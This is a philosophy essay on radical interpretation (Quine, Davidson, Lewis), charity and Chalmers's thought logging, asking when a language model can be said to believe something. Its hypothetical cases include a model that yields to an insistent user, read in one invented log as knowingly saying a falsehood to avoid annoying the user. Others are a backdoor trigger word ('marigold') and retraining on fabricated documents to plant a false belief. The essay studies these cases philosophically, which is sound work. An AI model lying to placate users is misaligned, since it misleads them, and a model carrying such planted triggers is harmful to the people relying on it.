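# When a Language Model Can Be Said to Believe a Proposition: Radical Interpretation, Theories of Content, and Honesty

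## What it means to say that a language model believes something

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of human writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are made this way. People who use or study these assistants often describe them as they would describe one another, saying that a model knows the capital of France, thinks a file is in another folder, or lied about running the tests. Philosophers disagree about whether any such description is literally true. The disagreement matters in practice because a lie, as most people understand the word, is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false, so showing that a model lied requires showing that it believed something.

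In the 1970s, the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how an interpreter could work out what a person believes, wants and means from facts that can be stated without mentioning any of these things. Davidson named this task radical interpretation. Philosophers have since proposed that a good interpretation should make the subject largely right (charity), or make sense of what the subject does (rationality), or tie the subject's inner states to whatever causes them or whatever they carry information about. These constraints mostly support the same interpretation of a person, but they can support different interpretations of a language model.

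### Belief, proposition, content

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than people do in ordinary English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) uses it for the attitude people have, roughly, whenever they take something to be the case or regard it as true. In this sense, a person can believe that there is a coffee mug on the desk without feeling any conviction about it or having reflected on it.

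People believe propositions. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses. It can be true or false, and different sentences can express the same one, as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra ist die Hauptstadt Australiens" do. Philosophers dispute what propositions are. Some take them to be structures made of concepts, and others take them to be sets of possible worlds, meaning all the ways things could be that would make the sentence true. For a machine that handles text, the difference between sentences and propositions matters more than that dispute, because a system might be extremely good with sentences without having any attitude toward the propositions they express.

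A propositional attitude is a state, such as believing, wanting or supposing, that is directed at a proposition. One person believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, another wishes it were, and a third supposes it for the sake of argument. Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that an observer of an AI system needs to know the attitude as well as the proposition, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. Content is the more general term for what a state or sentence represents as being so. A map has content too, even if nothing in it resembles a sentence.

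Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief written as a number between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain today thinks the chance of rain is one in four. People can also believe things they aren't thinking about. A person who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers call this a standing or dispositional belief, and contrast it with an active judgment, which happens at a particular time, such as when someone works out that France has won more medals than Australia.

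### How a language model works

A preliminary program cuts a model's input text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Strawberry" may enter as "str", "aw" and "berry". *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's trouble counting the r's in the word therefore looks more like a limit of perception than of thought.

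Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe what happens next. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises them by mixing in information from other tokens, so that in "The student chose the class because it was easy" the numbers for "it" come to reflect "class". The values that arise along the way are the activations, and they exist only while the model is processing a particular text. How each layer transforms its input depends on another set of numbers, the weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next unless someone trains the model again. At the end of the stack the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far:

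P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The surrounding software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of a hundred tokens takes a hundred rounds.

The weights come from training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a body of text that often runs to trillions of words, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but cannot reliably hold a conversation or follow instructions. Posttraining turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good responses, and then on people's rankings of its own responses, to favour those that are helpful, honest and harmless. The most advanced models are then trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

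Chalmers maps the distinction between belief and judgment onto a model's weights and activations. If a model has standing beliefs, the weights encode them, and if it makes judgments, those are in the activations. This mapping does not establish that a model has beliefs or makes judgments.

A model's credences can't be read directly from its output probabilities. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 after the words "The capital of Australia is". That number is the probability of one string in one context. The model could express the same proposition as "It's Canberra" or "Canberra, though people often guess Sydney", and each of these strings has its own probability. If the model is asked to continue the transcript of a pub quiz full of wrong answers, "Sydney" may be an excellent prediction. According to Millière and Buckner, the philosophers Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street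 conclude that any attempt to derive a credence in a proposition from token probabilities faces an intractable "bridging problem".

### The claim that a model only predicts strings

The best-known case against saying that language models believe things starts from this mechanism. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022), an AI researcher at Imperial College London, considers a model that is given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and continues with "Neil Armstrong". He argues that, in an important sense, the user has asked which words are most likely to follow, given the statistics of public text, rather than who walked on the Moon. The model also completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star" and a sentence about Frodo Baggins's return with "the Shire". It matters a great deal to the reader that the Moon landing is a fact about the world, Frodo's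 return is a fact about a novel, and the little star is barely even a fictional object, but the model performs the same operation in each case.

According to this argument, a model that "knows" that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" does not thereby know that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Otherwise, knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle twinkle" would amount to knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which is not something that can be known. Posttraining changes little on this account, because the model still predicts which words are most likely to come next, now from among those that users and raters would approve of.

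Shanahan argues that attributing beliefs to the bare model, the weights and architecture alone, is a category mistake, like saying that Wikipedia knew where Burundi is. Shanahan accepts that a whole chatbot could intelligibly be said to have beliefs, but denies that a simple one has them. Shanahan's reason, which has little to do with prediction, is that believing things about a shared world requires the ability to revise those beliefs in light of evidence from that world, and a simple chatbot cannot go and look for such evidence.

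That second ground weakens as systems change, and Shanahan has acknowledged this. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) clarifies that the claim was about when the word "belief" is appropriate, and rejects the reading on which a chatbot is "just" a predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. The word applies most naturally when someone walks over to a pot, looks in, and reports whether it is full. Systems that take in images, fetch web pages, run code or control a robot come progressively closer to that case, and the word needs fewer caveats for each. An assistant that searches the web before answering is already closer to it than the question-answering system of 2022.

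The objection that still stands is that a correct answer does not by itself settle whether a model believes anything. *Are language models rational?* (2024) considers a quick argument for belief, on which models correctly answer what the capital of France is, so people naturally take them to know it, and whatever knows something about the world has beliefs about the world. The paper replies that carrying information is not enough, because believing requires an internal state that is a state of believing. An encyclopedia, for example, carries plenty of information but has no beliefs.

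But the prediction claim does not show that models lack beliefs. Millière and Buckner call the inference from "developers pretrained it to predict tokens" to "all it does is predict tokens, so it cannot reason" the "redescription fallacy". The inference fails because posttraining optimises the model for other things, and because the objective that shaped a system is not a full description of what the system does. Evolution shaped human brains by their effect on reproduction, yet people can do arithmetic. Chalmers argues that predicting text as well as possible may require generally true beliefs about the world the text describes. Whether it does is an empirical question about trained models.

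A system can be accurately described both in terms of its mechanism and in terms of beliefs. A pocket calculator moves charge through transistors, and it also adds. Chalmers defends this pluralism for AI. An account of the algorithm may predict a system's outputs more accurately, but people would struggle to follow it. It would also leave out why the system acted as it did, and omit generalisations that can be stated in terms of goals and beliefs.

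However, a description isn't justified just because it is compatible with the facts about a mechanism. Nothing about transistors rules out describing the calculator as hoping for a round number, but that description doesn't help us explain or predict what the calculator does. Some evidence suggests that describing language models as having beliefs is more useful. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that a single inferred number, read as a degree of belief, predicts the responses of highly capable models to many different prompts about the same case, though they leave open whether belief consists in this kind of predictive success. The question is therefore what would justify describing a model in terms of belief, in addition to the description of its mechanism that everyone accepts.

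### Setting minds aside

Part of the difficulty is the word "belief". *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a comic dialogue on a statistics blog, depicts a speaker trying to present research on what models believe. The audience objects to "beliefs", so the speaker offers "probability distribution", then "belief-like representation", and finally "risk representations". Someone then protests that models don't feel things. Chalmers has proposed two ways to avoid this kind of dispute.

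One option is to widen the category of propositional attitudes. A thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, even if it has no mind. Chalmers calls such states generalized propositional attitudes. They include the models, goals and probabilities that engineers already talk about. Their objects need not be structured like sentences, so a mouse's map-like representation of places also counts. Someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness or understanding can accept that an AI system has generalized attitudes and keep the stricter view of belief.

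The other way is to stipulate a new term. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the models people talk to have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He defines quasi-belief in terms of behaviour alone. A system has a quasi-belief in a proposition if it behaves in a way that an observer, using an appropriate scheme of interpretation, can interpret as believing that proposition (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). Interpretationists, who think that a system has just those attitudes that the best interpretation assigns to it, offer the same formula as a theory of belief itself. Chalmers notes that most philosophers reject that theory, and he uses the formula to define quasi-belief without adopting it as a theory of belief.

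A system needs very little to have quasi-beliefs, as Chalmers says. A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, quasi-believes that an apartment has a certain layout if it stores a map showing that layout. Congdon objects that the 1960s chatbot ELIZA would then have quasi-desires as well, and that the term obscures whatever separates ELIZA from a current model. This seems a fair complaint about what the term leaves out, but it is a weaker objection to the term itself, since Chalmers introduced it to postpone the question Congdon wants answered.

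A bigger limitation is that the definition's last clause doesn't specify which interpretation schemes are appropriate. A scheme that looks only at the present conversation will assign different quasi-beliefs from one that looks at everything the model would say in any conversation. Charity and rationality are rival proposals about how to choose between schemes. Generalized attitudes face a similar problem, because we still need an account of what makes an internal state represent Canberra and not the word "Canberra". Most of the question of what it means for a model to believe something therefore remains even if we set aside whether it has a mind.

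### The five cases

Suppose we ask an assistant what the capital of Australia is. The answer is Canberra, but people often think it is Sydney, which is larger and more famous, so a model's training text probably contains both the fact and the error. The cases below are hypothetical, and I chose them because the assistant's answer changes while the fact does not.

Sceptics often cite changes of this sort. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a "robustness strategy", which assumes that a system with a capacity should show it on every task for which that capacity suffices, and so treats each failure as a reason to doubt that the system has it. They also warn that a failure may have some other explanation, as when a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry". Chalmers allows that a model whose verdict depends on the prompt may be in the condition that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between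 believing", in which people lack a definite belief but perhaps have something that holds relative to a context.

As a baseline, suppose a user asks a model what the capital of Australia is, with nothing else in the conversation, and the model answers "Canberra". Does the model believe that Canberra is the capital, or does it only tend to produce that word after words like those?

The conversation with the insistent user begins in the same way, but the user then replies that the model is wrong, that they grew up in Australia, and that the capital is Sydney. After a round or two, the model apologises and agrees. Its weights are the same as before. Has the model changed its mind, is it going along with something it takes to be false, or did it never have a settled view?

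In the character case, the user asks the model to play a boastful tour guide who gets everything wrong. When the user asks for Australia's capital, the guide says it is Sydney. Congdon observes that prompting a model to act as a villain immediately inverts its quasi-beliefs, and takes this as a sign that they are predictions tied to a context, not psychological states. A human actor can say the same line without believing it. Does anything here believe that Sydney is the capital, and if so, is it the model or the guide?

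A developer changes the model's weights by retraining it on thousands of invented news reports, textbooks and travel guides that all treat Sydney as the capital of Australia. The model now answers "Sydney" when asked plainly in a fresh conversation. The nearest real parallel that Chalmers discusses is an experiment in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not mention the Eiffel Tower when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called". How widely would a model's other answers have to change before the change counted as a new belief, and what would show that the old belief had gone?

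In the trigger-word case, a developer trains the model to answer "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital if the prompt contains the word "marigold", and to answer normally otherwise. The same weights produce both answers, each with complete regularity. Does the model believe that Canberra is the capital and say something else on cue, does it believe different things at different times, or is there no fact about which of these is right?

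## The problem of radical interpretation

The trigger-word case raised the question of whether there is any fact about which description of the model is right. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised the same doubt about people in 1960. He imagined a linguist who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has no dictionary or bilingual helper. A rabbit runs past, and the speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit" and tests the guess by pointing at other things and asking "Gavagai?" If the speaker assents when shown rabbits and dissents when shown owls, the guess looks good.

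But other translations fit the same answers, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains. Whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached rabbit part, such as an ear that is still on the rabbit. A second linguist who translates "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" will find that the speaker assents on exactly the right occasions. To decide between the translations, the linguist might point to the ear, then to the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But this requires translating the speaker's words for "is the same as", and those words might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", in which case a "yes" fits both translations.

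Quine concluded that neither translation is the correct one, because there is no fact the linguist could learn that would decide between them. He held that the physical facts settle all the facts there are, and that the physical facts relevant to meaning are people's dispositions to assent and dissent. If those dispositions fit two translations, no other fact makes one of them right. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that the evidence in every science fits more than one theory, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about trees, for example. Quine replied that translation is worse off, because the choice between translations stays open even after we have settled on a complete theory of nature.

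Quine's conclusion depends on his assumption that only observable behavior bears on what a speaker means. Someone who thinks the speaker's inner workings also matter can accept his rabbit example and still reject his conclusion.

### Davidson: belief and meaning together

Davidson, who was Quine's student, wanted the interpreter to produce a theory that gives the conditions under which each of the speaker's sentences is true. A language has indefinitely many sentences, so the theory has to derive these conditions from a limited stock of assumptions about words. For German, it might assume that "Schnee" refers to snow and that "ist weiss" is true of white things, and derive:

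"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

Davidson took this machinery from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had used it to define truth for formal languages. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, Tarski explained truth in terms of translation, and Davidson reversed this by using truth to explain meaning.

An obvious objection is that "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green" is also correct, since snow is white and grass is green. Davidson replied that a theory that reaches this result by making "Schnee" refer to grass will be wrong about other sentences, such as "Das ist Schnee" said by a German speaker pointing at a snowdrift. He also required the theory's results to hold as laws. The grass version does not, because if snow were black, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false whatever colour the grass was.

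Davidson's interpreter relies on evidence about which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. The interpreter may be able to tell that someone holds "Es regnet" true without knowing what it means. But people hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. An interpreter who knew either the meaning or the belief could infer the other, but a radical interpreter knows neither. Davidson addresses this problem with the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker mostly believes what anyone sensible would believe in that situation, works out meanings on that basis, and revises both the meanings and the assumed beliefs as more evidence comes in.

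This method still leaves some choices open. Someone who calls emeralds "blue" might mean green and be right, or mean blue and be wrong. Davidson thought an interpreter could choose either description and compensate by adjusting other parts of the interpretation. He also accepted that an interpreter could systematically reassign the references of individual words without affecting which sentences are true. Unlike Quine, he did not infer that there are no facts about meaning. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures. The comparison seems to fit the emerald example less well, since the speaker has a false belief on one interpretation and not on the other.

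### Lewis: solving for Karl

*Radical interpretation* (Lewis, 1974) gives the interpreter much more to work with. The interpreter knows all the facts about a man called Karl as a physical system (P), including the masses and charges of his particles, his history, and how he would have behaved had things gone differently. The interpreter must use P to work out Karl's beliefs and desires as expressed in our language (Ao), the same attitudes as expressed in Karl's language (Ak), and the meanings of Karl's sentences (M). Lewis uses the interpreter to ask how P could determine Ao, Ak and M.

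Lewis proposed six constraints on the solution:

- Under charity, Karl believes and desires roughly what he ought to, given the life he has led. This rules out beliefs that nobody would form from Karl's experience. It leaves room for mistakes, since Karl's evidence may have misled him.
- Under rationalization, Karl's beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for what he does. An interpreter can't say that Karl wants to stay dry, knows it is raining and has an umbrella in his hand, and leave it unexplained why he doesn't open it.
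- Under truthfulness, Karl is willing to assert only what he thinks very probably true. Without this constraint, an interpreter could give Karl's words almost any meaning and put the resulting falsehoods down to lying.
- Generativity requires the meanings of Karl's sentences to follow from a finite and reasonably simple set of rules. This excludes a scheme on which "Schnee" means snow in most sentences and salt in a few arbitrary ones.
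- Manifestation requires Karl's beliefs to show in his dispositions to speak, unless he is deceiving himself or doesn't understand what belief and meaning are. An interpreter can't credit an ordinary speaker with a rich set of opinions that nothing could get him to voice.
- The triangle principle requires Ao, Ak and M to agree. If Karl has the belief he would express as "Schnee ist weiss", and that sentence means that snow is white, then he believes that snow is white. An interpreter can't assign him that belief and also translate the sentence as "salt is white".

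According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis thought Davidson had relied on charity, generativity and the triangle principle, and had paid too little attention to desire and action. Lewis instead started with Karl's attitudes, using charity and rationalization to infer them from Karl's behaviour as a whole. He then used truthfulness and the remaining constraints to work out what Karl's sentences mean.

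Lewis conjectured, without proof, that no two radically different interpretations would satisfy all six constraints perfectly. If two did, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. He accepted that milder indeterminacy would probably remain, including Quine's choice between rabbits and stages in a rabbit's life.

### What Lewis did not claim

Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, argues that many critics have attacked a theory Lewis did not hold, partly because the 1974 paper left out or simplified so much. The paper makes it look as if Karl's beliefs are whatever best fits his own evidence and behaviour. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, called his original statement of the problem "unduly individualistic". On his considered view, a belief is an inner state that counts as that belief because of the causal role it typically plays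 in members of Karl's kind. Karl might believe he is a fool even though nothing in his conduct suggests it, because he is in a state that plays the role of that belief in other people.

It is hard to say what kind a language model belongs to. The kind could be all models with the same architecture, all models trained in a similar way, or everything people call an assistant. A model trained to say "Sydney" in response to the word "marigold" is typical of very few of these groups, so the choice of kind could affect what we say it believes.

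Elliott also objects to treating charity and rationalization as two separate judges, one of which looks only at Karl's evidence and the other only at his behaviour. Lewis cared about how the two connect, including in situations that never arise. Someone who is afraid of clowns is disposed to run from red noses and silly shoes, even if the circus never comes to town. In a simplified form of Lewis's principle, write C for Karl's credences, U for how much he values each possible outcome, and C(· | e) for his credences after learning e. Then:

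Karl's state amounts to having credences C and utilities U only if it meets two conditions for every possible body of evidence e. First, learning e would put him in a state that amounts to having credences C(· | e) and utilities U. Second, that new state would make him do whatever has the highest expected utility by those credences and utilities.

Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely Karl thinks each one is. The principle ties the interpretation of Karl's present state to everything he would believe and do after learning something new.

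Some critics think Lewis needs a prior account of what Karl perceives and which options he has. Elliott replies that Lewis defines experiences, beliefs, desires and options together. A state that round things typically cause is a good candidate for an experience of something round, but only if it also produces the beliefs and behaviour we would expect from someone who has seen something round.

Lewis wrote that our everyday understanding of one another credits people with only "a modicum of rationality", so an interpretation that explains away all of Karl's inconsistencies could be wrong because it makes him too rational. Elliott adds that Lewis did not rely on the theorems that recover a person's credences from their choices, and that these theorems require much more idealised subjects. If Elliott is right, a language model that sometimes contradicts itself could still have beliefs on Lewis's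 theory. The theory is vague about how much inconsistency is too much, and Lewis seems to have been content with that.

### Evidence of belief, or what belief is

On the evidential reading, an interpreter uses these constraints to find out what Karl believes, and Karl has his beliefs whether or not anyone can work them out. Charity is a good rule on this reading because people are in fact mostly right about their surroundings. On the constitutive reading, having certain beliefs consists in satisfying the constraints. Davidson thought of rationality in this way. In his view, a creature whose behaviour shows too little consistency has no thoughts for an interpreter to find.

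Lewis, as Elliott reads him, combined parts of both. The constraints specify what a state must do to count as a belief, but the belief is whichever inner state does it. Similarly, a carburettor is defined by what it must do, but the part itself is a piece of metal that a mechanic can find under the bonnet.

The readings differ on the trigger-word case. Suppose two interpretations fit everything the model would ever say. On one, the model always believes that Canberra is the capital but says "Sydney" when the word "marigold" appears. On the other, "marigold" changes its belief. If the constraints are only evidence of what the model believes, one interpretation may still be correct, and a better method might reveal which. If belief consists in fitting the best interpretation of behaviour, there is nothing further for any method to discover. On Lewis's view, it would be worth looking inside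 the model to see whether the state that normally produces "Canberra" is still present and active when the trigger appears.

Curry (2020) argues in *Interpretivism and norms* that interpretationists should give up constitutive norms, meaning standards that everyone who attributes beliefs must aim to meet. Curry imagines a Catholic parishioner who goes to mass every Sunday and professes the creed, but says she is unsure about "the whole Easter thing". The deacon thinks she doesn't believe in the resurrection and the priest thinks she does, even though they agree about everything she does, thinks and feels.

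Davidson would say that at most one of them is right, because one description must make the parishioner more intelligible. The philosopher Daniel Dennett would favour whichever description predicts her behaviour better over the long run, and would say that if they tie, no further fact settles which is right. Curry thinks neither standard has the authority these philosophers give it. People attribute beliefs to predict one another, but also to judge, regulate behaviour and manage impressions, and how they do it varies within and between cultures. Curry adopts Schwitzgebel's idea that someone believes something if their dispositions match a stereotype of believing it. The parishioner matches the priest's stereotype but not the deacon's. Curry concludes that both men are right, and that what she believes is relative to who is describing her.

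Curry considers the worry that, without constitutive norms, nothing would make the priest's stereotype a stereotype of belief. The priest might, for example, count people as believers for supporting the Alabama football team and not laughing at his toupee. Curry answers that people don't use stereotypes like this, because evolution and social pressure keep their stereotypes tied to how others take the world to be.

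I don't think this answer is enough. It explains why people's stereotypes stay on the subject of belief, but it takes for granted what that subject is. A stereotype built from football and toupees would not be about belief even if everyone in the parish used it, because it has nothing to do with taking something to be true and acting accordingly. That looks like a constraint on what belief is, close to the role Lewis described. Lewis can also accommodate the parishioner. He expected our everyday concept of belief to leave unusual cases largely unsettled, so she may be a borderline case. But Curry's examples count against the stronger claim that a single aim, such as prediction, always picks out the one correct interpretation.

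If Curry were right, a model that gave in to the insistent user might believe its new answer relative to the user but not relative to its developer. Whether it had lied would then depend on who was interpreting it. Curry allows that there may also be "cognitive states of belief", which scientists posit to explain how a mind works and which do not vary with the observer. Researchers who look for beliefs inside a model are presumably looking for such states.

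### When Karl is a language model

Lewis did not think of interpreting Karl as a real-life task, because nobody has that much information about a person. Chalmers points out that we come much closer to having it for an AI system. He proposes computational interpretation, which starts from the computational facts about a system and solves for its propositional attitudes, without needing physical details such as the masses and charges of the particles in its chips. For a neural network, the computational facts include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. The interpreter can also use relevant facts about the system's environment.

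A developer has nearly all of this on file and can rerun the model from the same starting point as often as necessary. Quine's linguist could not return a speaker to the moment before he first saw the rabbit. These reruns are directly relevant on Lewis's theory, because what Karl believes depends partly on how he would respond to evidence he never gets. With the insistent user, a researcher can go back to the moment before the objection and substitute a user who quotes an atlas, one who gives no reason, or one who insists on Melbourne. If the model gives in equally to all of them, it is harder to argue that it was weighing evidence.

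However, researchers can have a model's numbers without understanding them, and we do not yet have a complete theory for inferring attitudes from computational facts. Chalmers adds that there are limits in principle, since no general procedure can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Researchers outside the companies often can't see the weights of commercial models, so they have only behaviour to interpret, like Davidson's interpreter.

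The subject's language is also much less foreign. A model writes in English, so Lewis's Ao and Ak seem to coincide, and Chalmers thinks that models arguably inherit the meanings of the words they use. But Davidson held that we have to interpret speakers of our own language too. An interpreter could claim that the model retrained to say that Sydney is the capital of Australia means "largest city" by "capital", which would make its answer true. This interpretation fails if the model still says that the capital of Brazil is Brasília and not São Paulo. A shared language gives the interpreter a good starting assumption, which the model's other answers can support or undermine.

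Davidson's interpreter can tell when a speaker sincerely assents to a sentence, but a language model has no obvious attitude of holding a sentence true. A model may produce the same sentence, "Sydney is the capital of Australia", as an answer, as a line for a boastful tour guide it is playing, or as part of a quiz transcript. Asking the model whether the sentence is true does not solve the problem, because a model playing the tour guide would also say yes. Lewis's truthfulness constraint has the same problem, because it applies only to assertions and the interpreter must first identify which outputs are assertions.

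Lewis could begin with what Karl does when he isn't talking, but a pure language model does little except produce text. Chalmers finds it tricky to say whether such a model's attitudes would be mainly about words or also about the world. Models that act as agents give the interpreter more evidence. Suppose an assistant has agreed with the insistent user that Sydney is Australia's capital, and the user then asks it to book a flight to the capital. If it books one to Canberra, that is evidence that it did not believe what it said.

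### Logging a model's thoughts

Chalmers proposes thought logging as a concrete goal for computational interpretation. A thought-logging system would take the computational facts about an AI system and produce a running list of the AI system's propositional attitudes. In his example, the log of a chess-playing system records the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. He notes that Lewis had already suggested a format in which each entry gives the attitude, its degree, the time, and a sentence that expresses the proposition.

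A complete log would be impossible if a system has infinitely many attitudes. Anyone who believes that Canberra is the capital arguably also believes that Canberra is the capital or pigs can fly, and infinitely many similar propositions. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only active judgments, the most significant attitudes, or those relevant to a particular query. He would also like logs to show which attitudes were the reasons for others and which internal mechanisms produced each one. He expects the work to take decades.

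*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, objects that there may be no unique log to recover. Interpretationism holds that an agent's attitudes are those the best interpretation assigns. If several incompatible interpretations satisfy every constraint equally well, what goes into the log depends on choices the interpreter has already made. The log would then be a useful description of the system, but it would not report determinate attitudes inside it. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or justify constraints, such as ideal rationality, that are strict enough to leave one interpretation.

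The following two invented logs show why this matters. Both are for the moment when the model gives in to the insistent user.

| Entry | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Canberra is the capital of Australia (credence 0.95) | Canberra is the capital of Australia (credence 0.2) |
| Judgment | The user will be annoyed if I disagree again (credence 0.8) | The user grew up in Australia and would know (credence 0.9) |
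| Goal | The user is not annoyed | The user has the right answer |
| Action | I say that Sydney is the capital | I say that Sydney is the capital |

In log A the model says something it believes is false, and in log B it makes an honest mistake. Either log would explain the reply. Reruns, the flight booking or the model's activations could help us decide between them, so this pair does not yet show that there is no fact of the matter about what the model believes. The objection requires pairs that fit all possible evidence equally well. Quine argued that such pairs exist for human speakers, and Lewis doubted that the two interpretations in any such pair would differ radically. The abstract gives no example of such a pair for an AI agent.

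Requiring ideal rationality also seems the wrong way to choose between interpretations. If a model's answers conflict from one prompt to the next, there may be no ideally rational set of beliefs and desires that fits them all, in which case the interpreter could not attribute any to the model. Lewis's weaker standard avoids this problem, but it leaves more cases where several interpretations fit equally well.

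Davidson's comparison with temperature scales suggests another response. He came to think of meaning as the structure that all acceptable interpretations share. A thought log could likewise include only the entries on which those interpretations agree, and mark the rest as unsettled. That would be enough for many purposes. But if logs A and B remained tied, the shared log would include the model's reply but not its credence in Canberra, which we would need to tell whether it lied.

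## Charity: interpreting a speaker as mostly right

Logs A and B differ on whether the model still believed that Canberra is the capital of Australia when it said Sydney. In log A, the model is right about the capital but says something it believes is false, and calling a speaker a liar isn't obviously more charitable than calling them mistaken. Philosophers have stated the principle of charity in several ways, which lead to different answers about which log to prefer.

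### Versions of the principle

N. L. Wilson introduced the principle of charity in 1959 as a rule about names. Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, sets out Wilson's example, in which a man called Charles says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to a certain Latin construction, and was married to Boudica. Suppose we understand Charles's other words but know no Roman history. If we could examine everyone who ever lived, we would find that one man fits everything except the marriage, and that someone else was married to Boudica. Under Wilson's rule, "Caesar" refers to whoever makes the largest number of Charles's statements true. That person is Julius Caesar, so Charles is wrong about the marriage.

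Wilson's rule counts only truths, so it would give the same answer if Charles had memorised a random list of sentences and happened to forget most of the false ones. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, extends the rule to all of a speaker's words at once and gives more weight to the commitments the speaker would be slower to abandon. Jackman also stresses that the rule helps an interpreter work out the meaning of the sentences a speaker holds true, but not which sentences those are.

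Quine cited Wilson but gave translators a more modest maxim: "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". If a whole community, as translated, accepts "p and q" but rejects p, the linguist has probably mistranslated "and". Siantonas compares this to David Hume's argument about miracles, in which we choose the less unlikely of two unlikely things. Quine's maxim is a reason to avoid attributing glaring errors to speakers, but not subtle ones. Jackman reads it as advice for discovering what words mean, whereas Wilson was trying to explain what gives them their meaning.

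Davidson's charity combines two principles. The principle of coherence requires an interpreter to find the speaker largely rational, with beliefs that mostly fit together and actions that make sense given those beliefs. The principle of correspondence requires the interpreter to find the speaker largely right about the world. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, finds three formulations of correspondence in Davidson's work: that speakers mostly agree with their interpreter, that the sentences they hold true are mostly true, and that their beliefs are mostly true, especially those prompted by their surroundings. Ludwig argues that only the third does what Davidson needs. When rain prompts a speaker to accept "Es regnet", it lets the interpreter infer that she believes it is raining, and so that the sentence means that it is raining.

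Richard Grandy proposed a principle of humanity in 1973. Interpreters who follow it model other people on themselves, and attribute the errors that they would make in the other person's place. In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party, looks at a man drinking a martini, and says "The man with a martini is a philosopher". The man is not a philosopher, but a philosopher is drinking a martini in the garden, where Paul can't see him. Paul's sentence would be true if he meant the man in the garden. Interpreters who follow Grandy's principle instead take Paul to mean the man in front of him, and to be wrong, because they would have made the same mistake in his place.

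Timothy Williamson's principle of knowledge maximization replaces truth with knowledge, so the correct interpretation is the one on which the subject knows the most. On this principle, too, Paul's sentence is about the man he is looking at, which is a sensible result. The sentence does not express knowledge on either reading, since Paul could be right about the man in the garden only by luck. But he knows many things about the man he is looking at, such as where that man is standing, and he knows nothing about the man in the garden.

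Siantonas modifies Williamson's principle to concern a subject's dispositions to gain knowledge. A traveller who reads the timetable boards at a station will tend to know more about the trains than one who eavesdrops on the staff, even if the boards are sometimes wrong. So, other things being equal, an interpretation on which a traveller trusts the boards is better than one on which the traveller relies on eavesdropping.

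### Why error might need a background of truth

Davidson had an argument that charity is more than a useful habit. It can be set out in five steps:

1. A false belief must be about something. Someone who wrongly believes that there is milk in the fridge has a belief about milk and a fridge.
2. The belief is about a fridge only because the person has many related beliefs, such as that fridges are cold and that there is one in the house.
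3. If most of these related beliefs were false of fridges, nothing would make them beliefs about fridges.
4. So a person can be wrong about fridges only if they are right about them in many other ways.
5. The same is true of every other subject, so nobody can be mostly wrong about everything.

Step 3 is the doubtful one. Davidson applied it so broadly that he questioned whether anyone has ever really believed that the earth is flat. Siantonas points out that Aristotle argued against named opponents who believed the earth was flat, and that this was reasonable before people had evidence such as the different stars visible from distant places. These opponents surely had a false belief about the earth rather than a true belief about something else.

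The step from 4 to 5 also needs more argument if it is meant to cover beliefs about our surroundings. Ludwig notes that many of the beliefs someone needs in order to have a concept are general. Having the concept of red, for example, requires believing that red is a colour and that surfaces take up space. Someone systematically deceived by a demon could believe all of this and still be wrong about every object in the room.

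Davidson also held that a speaker's beliefs are exactly those that a fully informed interpreter would attribute to them. This interpreter must start by matching sentences to the circumstances that cause the speaker to accept them, so most of the speaker's beliefs about those circumstances will be true.

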